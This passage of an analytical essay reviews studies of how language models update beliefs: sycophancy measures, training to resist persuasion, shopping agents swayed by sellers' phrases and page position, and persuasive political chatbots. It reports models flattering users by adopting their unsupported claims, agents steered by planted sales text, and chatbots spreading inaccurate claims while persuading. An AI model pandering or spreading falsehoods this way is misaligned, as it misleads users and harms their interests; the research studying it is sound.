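log odds after advice = w × log odds before + effect of the advice

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, so the starting belief counts in full. In arithmetic tests on nine open-weight models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If w were 0.4, a belief of 80 percent would count as only 64 percent, and disagreement from the 70 percent adviser would lower it to 43 percent. But agreement would only bring it back up to 80 percent, whereas Bayes' rule gives 90. Gemma responded slightly too strongly to agreement, so discounting its starting belief can't be the whole explanation.

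Kawada and Kellis also found that some models failed to use evidence they had. In logic puzzles, these models correctly rejected proposed answers when asked to check them, but adopted 93 to 100 percent of those rejected answers when solving the puzzles themselves.

### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy in language models includes agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants. A user can steer a sycophantic model to an answer by insisting on it, without giving any reasons. But a user's opinion is sometimes evidence, and a model that changes its answer may be treating it that way.

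*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy from the influence that anyone's opinion would have by asking models for a probability in three versions of a prompt. One contained no opinion, one gave a prediction from a named third party, and one gave the same prediction from the user. The difference between the last two shows how much more the model is influenced when the opinion is the user's. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.62 more than the third party's did, enough to move a probability from 50 to 65 percent. In GPT-4o-mini, the third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and the user's raised them by only 0.08 more. Without the third-party version, the whole 0.40 would have looked like sycophancy.

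Nobody had stated how reliable the evidence in these tasks was, so Atwell and colleagues asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. They applied Bayes' rule to the model's own figures and measured how far its final estimate was from the answer the rule gave. Where a model had already moved too far, the user's opinion increased its error, and where it had moved too little, the error usually fell. This is nearly arithmetic, because raising an estimate moves it away from a lower target and towards a higher one, so the researchers are right not to credit the models whose error fell with better reasoning.

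Their target also gives the user's opinion no weight. One of their tasks was to predict how a conversation, such as a negotiation, would end. If the user had taken part in the conversation, a sensible forecaster would give the user's prediction some weight, but this method would count that adjustment as an error.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) reduced this problem by choosing 349 claims about which a user was unlikely to have evidence the model lacked, and by removing prompts that offered such evidence. The model should then barely change its belief in response to the user's attitude, and any tracking of that attitude is excess. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, both in log-odds. AI judges estimated both beliefs from the text.

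Among leading models in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored +1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol +7, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash +16 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 +28. At +28, a model that expressed 50 percent confidence in a claim to a typical sceptic would express about 68 percent to a typical believer. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, and for which its truth mattered, the scores rose to +19, +18, +65 and +70 respectively. For example, a doctor might ask for a report justifying a patient's discharge and wrongly assert that there is no serious risk.

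Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) conclude in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when a model adopts a user's false claim, it is doing ordinary updating but giving a bare assertion too much weight. They tested the common explanation, that models agree in order to please, by telling models that only a factual grader, and not the user, would see their answer. The user's claim still had about the same effect. The models also followed credible outside sources more often than they followed the user, and followed a source more as its stated accuracy rose. The four models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the conclusion is right, a third party can steer a model in much the same way as its user can, by getting a confident claim into the text it reads.

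Tone can have a large effect too. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casually confident rebuttals changed 84.5 percent of answers, more than any other style. They also scored poorly on a measure of how much more often a rebuttal changes wrong answers than right ones.

### Training a model when to give way

Training a model to resist persuasion reduces sycophancy, but it can make the model ignore good evidence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong answers stopped accepting right ones, while models trained only to accept right answers accepted wrong ones too. Training on both kinds of example gave the best overall accuracy.

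*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how training a model only to resist disagreement affects its response to evidence. After a model answered, it received either bare disagreement or a reference note supporting the correct answer. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist bare disagreement made it 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one when shown the note. Training it both to resist bare disagreement and to respond to evidence made it 26 points less likely to abandon a correct answer and 1 to 10 points more likely to correct a wrong one. Across four models and four datasets, however, joint training still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations.

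Sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections seem to depend partly on the same weights. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small models and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities barely changed.

Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule as a training target. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that best matched the probabilities it had given. The user's extra influence, compared with a third party's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, but this was partly because the third party's influence rose from about zero to 0.66.

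Newer models aren't consistently better. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, put models through three rounds of argument. GPT-4o corrected 85 percent of its wrong answers when the arguments were sound and abandoned 51 percent of its right answers when they were misleading. Among small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 abandoned 90 percent of its right answers, up from 68 percent for Qwen2, and newer versions of Llama and Mistral also did worse than their predecessors. Qwen2.5 also accepted more good corrections than Qwen2, 98 percent compared with 85 percent, so it was easier to persuade in either direction. Training on both resisting and accepting persuasion helped here too, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4 to 77 percent.

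The 2026 models differ widely in how often they adopt suggested answers. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the answers suggested by a user and 27 percent of those suggested by a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus is much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also rejected many good corrections. It may have been stubborn, or so sure of its first answers that keeping most of them was consistent with Bayes' rule. Adoption rates can't distinguish these explanations without a measure of the model's confidence. A Pander Score near zero is similarly ambiguous, because a completely rigid model would also score near zero. There is good evidence that some recent models hardly pander in conversation, but neither result shows whether they still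 overreact to disagreement as Gemma did.

### What the standard needs, and what it leaves out

How rational a model appears can depend on how someone asks for its confidence. Atwell and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with two kinds of prompt, neither of which mentioned anyone's opinion. When they asked directly for probabilities, the model's estimates differed from the Bayesian answer by about 20 points (root-mean-square error). When they asked how many times out of ten it would call something true, the error was 42 points.

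How much confidence the model should lose also depends on how often it and the adviser make the same mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the adviser had trained on the same data, which gave Gemma some reason to expect shared mistakes. In the earlier example, the model and the 70 percent adviser would both be wrong on 6 questions in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated. If they were both wrong on 12, the model would be right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69 percent instead of 63. The model should then lose less confidence when the adviser disagrees, so the study may have understated Gemma's overreaction.

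When there are more than two options, the correct update also depends on which mistakes the adviser makes, as Kawada and Kellis show. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives B an 80 percent chance and A the other 20. An adviser who is right 70 percent of the time chooses A. If the adviser's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, the adviser would choose A only 10 percent of the time when B is correct, so the model's confidence in B should fall to 36 percent and the model should switch to A. If the adviser always chooses A when wrong, confidence in B should fall only to 63 percent, and the model should keep its answer. In ordinary conversation, a model isn't given the user's accuracy or typical mistakes.

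Bayes' rule also applies only to beliefs. It doesn't determine which outcomes are good, or how sure someone should be before acting. Keeping an answer at 63 percent confidence makes sense in a quiz, but a pharmacist who is 63 percent sure that a bottle contains the right drug should not hand it over. Atwell and colleagues included moral judgements in their tests, but there they could use the rule to check only whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other, so a model with appalling values could pass.

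A model can depart from Bayes' rule without anyone manipulating it, as a buyer does when overrating an honest delivery record. Gemma, for example, became overconfident just from seeing its own answer.

The prosecutor example showed that someone can steer even a judge who updates perfectly. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a careful user in a related way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who tells a chatbot what they believe and receives data chosen on the assumption that the belief is true. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but is misled because they treat the data as a fair sample. A researcher who also treated the data as a fair sample would find nothing wrong with the user's updating. They would find the problem only by comparing the chatbot's data with a fair sample of the evidence.

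## AI shopping agents and sellers' sales phrases

An AI agent that shops for someone also relies on evidence that other people have selected, because sellers write the product pages it reads. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured how much a single sales phrase changes what the agent buys. Their software, ABxLab, edits web pages before the agent reads them. It can add "This product is a best seller!" to one pair of headphones and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

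### A phrase on one product, the other or neither

In each trial, an agent had two product pages open in a simulated online shop and had to put the better product in the cart. Both products were from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart (out of 100) and prices at most 50 percent apart. Cherep and colleagues used 50 such pairs and 10 cues, such as "This product is a limited edition" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter had named the product a top pick. The cue was on the first product, the second or neither. They ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

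They then repeated the agents' trials with new pairs that had equal ratings, and again with those pairs at equal prices. The table gives the effects in percentage points for people and six of the models:

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cue | Cue, equal ratings | Cue, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
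| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The regression compares the two products within each trial, so each figure is roughly the gap between their shares of the choices. It can't be the rise from an even split, because that could be at most 50 points and GPT-4o's figure is 62.1. That figure means GPT-4o chose the cued product about 81 times in 100 and the other product 19 times. Compared with an even split, the cue added about 31 choices in 100 for GPT-4o and about 5 for people.

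Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people, but their data on cues support this only for some models. On the pairs that people also saw, the cue effect was above the human figure of 9.9 points for eight models and below it for nine. The largest effects come from the matched products, which the human group never saw. The human estimates are also imprecise, and only the cue effect is statistically significant. Averaged across all four features, every model responded more than people did, but much of that comes from ratings and prices, which are ordinary reasons to buy something.

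On the same product pairs, GPT-5's cue effect rose from 21.7 points when only the ratings were equal to 53.3 points when the prices were equal too. With equal ratings but different prices, Llama 4 Maverick almost always bought the cheaper product. The agents seem to choose by whatever difference remains between the products.

If two products are identical except for one favourable claim, even very weak evidence is enough to decide between them. An agent that picks the product with the claim every time may therefore be giving the claim no more weight than it deserves, and a sensible shopper might do the same.

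Some of the cues were also real offers. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item for anyone who wants two. With ratings and prices equal, it moved choices by 58 points for consumables such as cheese and by 49 points for durable goods such as cameras. Most people have much less use for a second camera than for more cheese, so the small difference suggests that the agents gave little weight to the offer's value.

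### How much more the agent will pay

To find out how strong a cue is, an experimenter can make the agent give something up for it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, raised the price of the cued product until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the premium at that point the cue's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the cued product when it costs g percent more than its rival, then

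price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

In one pair from the experiment, two over-ear headphones cost $129.99 each and have the same specifications and rating, but one description ends with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." Across six pairs of headphones at equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with this sentence in all 144 trials. The experimenters then raised that product's price by 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26 percent. GPT-4o still chose it more than half the time at 12 percent, but less than half the time at 18 percent. Linear interpolation puts the even split at 12.9 percent, which means the sentence was worth about $17 to the seller on a $130 product.

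Six cues each won at least 95 percent of GPT-4o's choices between headphones at equal prices:

| Sentence on the cued product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| The best-seller sentence, with a neutral sentence on the rival | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| The best-seller sentence, with nothing on the rival | 100% | 12.9% |
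| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |

On a $130 product, GPT-4o gave up a printed serial number for a saving of less than $3, but it took a saving of about $26 for it to give up an expert recommendation. Choice rates alone would make the two look about equally persuasive.

The choice rates are so similar because none can exceed 100 percent. Suppose the chance of choosing the cued product is

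1 / (1 + e^−(d − s × g))

where d is the pull of the cue and s is the agent's sensitivity to price. The chance is one half when d = s × g, so the price-equivalent is d / s. If s is 0.5, cues with pulls of 3, 6 and 10 have price-equivalents of 6, 12 and 20 percent. At equal prices, the agent chooses them 95.3, 99.8 and 99.995 percent of the time. In 144 trials, the second and third would usually look identical.

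Choice rates can even rank cues in the wrong order. GPT-4o chose the scarce headphones 95 percent of the time at equal prices but gave them up when they cost 1.6 percent more. It chose headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over ones that "1 out of 10 buyers returns" only 72 percent of the time, yet this preference lasted until they cost 22.3 percent more. The simple formula can produce this reversal only if s differs between cues, and it did. Each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 when neither product had a cue, by 0.3 with the best-seller sentence and by 0.1 with the wording about returns. Some cues apparently make the agent less sensitive to price in addition to making the product more attractive.

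*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found the same ceiling effect with brand names. It tested a language model on ten skincare products that differed only in name, one real and nine invented. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, ten times the rate expected by chance. Ten is the highest ratio possible with ten products, so the result gives only a minimum for the brand's strength.

### Taking the first option

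In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it viewed first, so the cues had little chance to affect its choice. To keep such habits from distorting their results, Buecheler and colleagues put the cue on each product equally often and placed the cued product first in half the trials. They ran 24 trials for each pair at each price.

Counterbalancing stops position from favouring the cue, but it can also hide position bias. An agent that always takes the first option will choose the cued product in exactly half of the balanced trials, so it looks indifferent to the cue when it may be ignoring both descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B took the first option about 97 percent of the time, so it was excluded from the comparisons. GPT-4o took the first option in 56 percent of all trials and about 65 percent of those with weak cues.

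A pooled price-equivalent depends on how often the cued product comes first. With the cue "Only a few left in stock", GPT-4o preferred the cued product up to a premium of 6.1 percent when it came first, but only 0.9 percent when it came second. The pooled figure is 1.6 percent rather than the midpoint, 3.5 percent, because Buecheler and colleagues average the two choice rates at each price before finding the premium at which the preference switches. This figure applies to a shop that shows each product first half the time.

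They also measured the value of the first position by showing each model two identical products and raising the price of the first. The position was worth a price increase of 1.0 percent with GPT-4o and 14.0 percent with GPT-4o mini. Platforms decide the order of products, so they, not the seller, have this influence.

Longer lists have the same problem. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed agents eight products in two rows of four, in random positions. In their model of the results, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude Sonnet 4's chance of buying it about fivefold, from 4.5 percent. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the official release favoured the top, so a model update could change a seller's share of sales even if the product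 and the page stayed the same.

### Comparing one model with another

A model that ignores prices will pay a large premium for almost anything. When one of two identical products cost 10 percent more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1 percent of the time, and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44 percent of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than double the price. Buecheler and colleagues record its price-equivalent as above 110 percent, the limit of their extended test, and don't rank it against the other models.

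Some price-equivalents are censored, meaning that the experiment gives only a limit for them. Most of the tests stopped at a price difference of 26 percent, so if an agent still chose the cued product more than half the time at that difference, the cue's price-equivalent is above 26 percent. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with "Only a few left in stock" 19 percent of the time, so the cue's price-equivalent for that model is zero or less. Finding the exact figure would have required making the cued product cheaper. An average or ranking that treats these limits as measurements would be meaningless.

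Among the models that did respond to price, the best-seller sentence was worth a price premium of 13.4 percent with Llama 3.3 70B, 12.9 with GPT-4o, 10.4 with GPT-4o mini, 9.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet figure is fragile because the model's median premium across its six pairs was about 10 percent, but it stopped following the cue early in some pairs, which lowered the pooled result.

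Most of the tests ran in July 2026, but several of the models were already old. GPT-4o, the only language model tested on the full set of cues, dates from 2024, as do GPT-4o mini, both Llama models and the Nova models. (Nova Pro was dropped because 21 percent of its replies had no usable answer.) ABxLab's models are from 2025 or earlier. These percentages are therefore better evidence about how to measure a cue than about the agents people use now.

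Price-equivalents also depend on what else is for sale. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a platform's "Overall Pick" badge was worth 65 percent of the price with GPT-4.1, 92 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 138 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are again ratios of pull to price sensitivity, but they use the logarithm of price, so the calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 is e^(1.060/1.623) − 1 = 0.92. The mix of products probably explains much of the gap between the badge and a seller's own sentence. The eight products were genuinely different, so a 10 percent price rise mattered far less than it does between near-identical headphones. A platform's badge may well also deserve more trust than a sentence written by the seller.

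### What an unverified claim deserves

Buecheler and colleagues distinguish cues that carry information from cues that only reword it. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same return rate. Unless the choice of wording is itself a clue, as it could be with the surgeon, a shopper who pays 22.3 percent more for one wording than for the other is making a mistake. The premium fell to between 14 and 19 percent in a repeat with four phrasings of the task. Other rewordings, such as 4.8 out of 5 for 9.6 out of 10, had no effect on GPT-4o, and even the one about returns had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

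"Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is informative if it is true, so some premium may be reasonable. Suppose the user would be happier with 100 out of 200 similar headphones than with the other 100, and that 60 of the better ones and 30 of the worse ones have sold over 10,000. If the platform checks every claim, the phrase is as strong a piece of evidence as the supplier's delivery record was. A product with the phrase has a 67 percent chance (60 in 90) of being one of the better ones, compared with 36 percent (40 in 110) for a product without it. Paying $17 more for a 30-point better chance makes sense if the better headphones are worth at least $56 more to the user.

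If nobody checks the claim and half of the sellers who don't qualify make it anyway, it appears on 80 of the better products and 65 of the worse ones. The chance that a product with the claim is better falls to 55 percent, and the better headphones would then have to be worth about $90 more to justify the $17. If every seller makes the claim, the agent should give it no weight.

The audit's sentences were true by stipulation, but the prompt didn't indicate that anyone had checked them. The two $130 headphones also had the same specifications and 4,400 ratings each, which suggests that they had sold in similar numbers. One is unlikely to be worth $56 more than the other, so GPT-4o probably overpaid. Its choices did depend somewhat on the content of the phrases, though. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for "Recommended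 by coffee experts".

A buyer should also consider why someone is making a claim. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a Bayesian listener who assumes that a speaker is trying to maximise

λ × the listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own benefit

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. A recommendation from a speaker with a low λ and a large commission tells this listener very little. In short scenarios that stated who was recommending a product and what they would earn, the judgements of four leading models correlated with the Bayesian answers at between 0.79 and 0.91. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for the three models tested were all below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised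 some of them to about 0.3. Even a high correlation would show only that the models discount some claims more than others in the right order, since a model could discount every claim by half as much as it should and still score perfectly.

An explicit label seems to help, but a seller's own sentence doesn't come with one. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to around 8 or 9 percent.

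Sellers have a strong incentive to learn which phrases work on agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of adding "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which may do little for a person already reading the reviews but can sway an agent. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine cues and chose the one with the highest price-equivalent for each product. In a fresh test, the chosen cue was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. If many sellers choose phrases this way, the most effective ones will appear on good and bad products alike and will stop being evidence of quality. An agent that keeps trusting them will then do worse than before.

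### Preselected groceries and satisfaction labels

Newer models are also easy to influence, at least when following a cue has no downside. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery. The agents used a browser to buy six items for a meal with friends, choosing between two products each time. In one version of the shop, one of the two was already selected. In another, one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

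In November, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, repeated the experiment with three models that output a choice directly and generate no text: Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. The table shows how often each kind of agent chose the target product:

| Agent | No cue | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language models, no reasoning | 50% | 92% | 96% |
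| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |

The shares without a cue are close to 50 percent by design, because each product was the target for half the agents.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which cues influence an agent without making it immune to them. But an agent has more reason to resist a preselected box, which carries almost no information about the milk, than a satisfaction label, which might be informative. An agent that reasons, ignores the box and follows the label could be making better use of the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, which is about what one would expect if the box no longer mattered.

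Kaltenpoth and colleagues link the strong effect of preselection on their three models to fast, automatic decision-making. But the language models followed the label more than the preselection even with reasoning switched off, so a lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also differed slightly in their instructions and software. And an agent that keeps a preselected product can move on without clicking on either product, so the three models may have kept it to save steps.

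Shares near 100 percent also raise the ceiling problem again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction label every time. In the price audit, it also chose the "#1 best-selling" headphones every time at equal prices, but stopped choosing them when they cost 8 percent more. Following a cue never cost the user anything in the grocery experiment, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have followed it at a real cost to the user.

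### Judging the agent by its user's wishes

A shopping agent chooses for someone else, so its choices can be judged by that person's wishes. To test whether six models' choices reflected those wishes, Cherep and colleagues added a line about the user. When the line read "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of the cues almost disappeared and occasionally reversed. When it said that the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents followed the cues almost every time.

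Comparing the agent's purchase with the user's wishes separates two cases that look the same in the choice counts. If the user distrusts experts and the agent still buys the experts' pick, the cue has steered it away from what the user wanted. If the user likes to follow experts, the same purchase is what they asked for. An experimenter can tell these cases apart without deciding how much an endorsement is worth. In the main ABxLab trials, the user had expressed no wishes beyond getting the best product, so an experimenter can't use this standard to judge whether those agents chose badly.

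Instructions can also reveal an influence that the agent fails to resist. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position, but the agents still favoured products at the top of the page. This is a clear failure, because the user has ruled out position as a reason. When also told to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but a position bias remained.

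Agents can also serve users badly by following a stated wish too literally. In ABxLab, a single preference tended to override everything else. When agents were told that the user was on a tight budget, they bought the cheaper product and mostly ignored its rating, although people on tight budgets usually still want products that work.

A user's wishes also don't make a seller's claim true. Someone who values expert advice wants the agent to follow actual experts, but "Recommended by audio experts" is only the seller's word that they exist. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) adds an evidence check to the agent. Before a purchase, a second model reads the user's main concern and the product information, and judges whether there is positive evidence that the product resolves the concern. If there isn't, the agent has to ask the user to confirm the purchase. For someone worried about battery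 life, a best-seller claim should fail this check and "up to 30 hours of battery life" might pass, though that figure also comes from the seller.

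## Political conversations with chatbots

Whoever runs a chatbot can choose which side it argues in a political conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far such conversations move people's opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. Each model had instructions to persuade the person to adopt a set position, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

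In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and it moved people who had disagreed at first by 15.2 points. These figures are shifts along a scale, so they don't give a persuasion rate, which would require knowing how many people switched from opposition to support.

About 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with people after a longer gap, typically ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points and was no longer detectable. As with Fox News, how long the effect lasts can't show whether the change was reasonable, because people forget sound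 arguments too.

### Size, training, prompts and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots separately. The table shows how much each one added to the effect:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---:|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, all models | 1.6 |
| The same, among models the researchers had fine-tuned identically | 1.8 |
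| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-source models | 0.3 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

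The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the one it scored highest was used. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning a model to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

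To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. No version added more than a point. The choice of prompt mattered more. Asking for facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Asking the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

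### More claims, and more false ones

The prompts that produced the most factual claims also tended to persuade the most. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few prompts, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

The chatbots were less accurate when they made more claims. A model with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The facts-and-evidence prompt produced more than 25 claims per conversation and the others fewer than 10. If these counts are rounded to 25 and 10, the facts-and-evidence prompt gave each person about twice as many accurate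 claims as the other prompts did (15.5 against 7.8) and about four times as many inaccurate ones (9.5 against 2.2).

The false claims may not have added any persuasive force of their own. David Rand, a co-author of the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot under pressure to supply facts eventually runs out of good ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The results across all conditions are better evidence, because the number of inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

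### Did the claims cause the persuasion?

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims the chatbot made. People who ask more questions would draw more claims out of the chatbot, and they may also be readier to change their minds, which would make claims look persuasive even if the claims had no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing averages for whole prompts, since random assignment gives each prompt a similar mix of people.

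A prompt changes more than the number of claims, though. The shift in opinions can be attributed to the number of claims only if the prompts affected opinions in no other way, or if their other effects were unrelated to that number. Suppose a prompt adds ten claims and a more authoritative tone, and moves opinions by 3 extra points. If the claims caused the whole shift, each was worth 0.3 points. If the tone caused 2 of the 3 points, each claim was worth only 0.1. The averages would be the same in both cases, so they can't separate the two effects, just as swapping "he" for "she" changed a patient's gender and the wording together.

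The number of claims alone does not seem to explain the study's results. Using the reward model with open-source models added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Either each of these claims added about 2 points, or most of the gain came from something else, such as better arguments.

Two later studies changed the claims more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments limited the AI to roughly the message length and typing speed of a human debater. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points for each claim removed, to the level of debaters with extra coaching. But the messages were also shorter and slower, and people found the conversations less enjoyable.

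Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories its users believed. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to be brief, it made about 18 claims instead of 26. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Belief instead fell by 13.8 points, and the 95 percent interval rules out an effect more than about 1.5 points smaller than the standard version's. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. So there is good evidence that including some evidence matters, but much weaker evidence that adding more does. The chatbot without evidence also told more stories, which complicates the first of these conclusions.

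A cleaner experiment would take one message with 20 claims, delete some at random and fill the gaps with neutral text. It would also need to measure what people do, because in earlier work cited in the write-up of the 2026 experiments, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that supported one candidate or the other and had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the American sample included 2,306 people and that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

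Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports how far chatbots moved voters on a 100-point scale. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot discussing Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and one discussing Donald Trump's policies moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar trials before the 2025 elections, with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In the American trials, the chatbots mostly changed how warmly people felt about a candidate and seldom changed how they planned to vote.

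*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues also coded 27 persuasive strategies and found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. When they stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

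### Learning from a partisan

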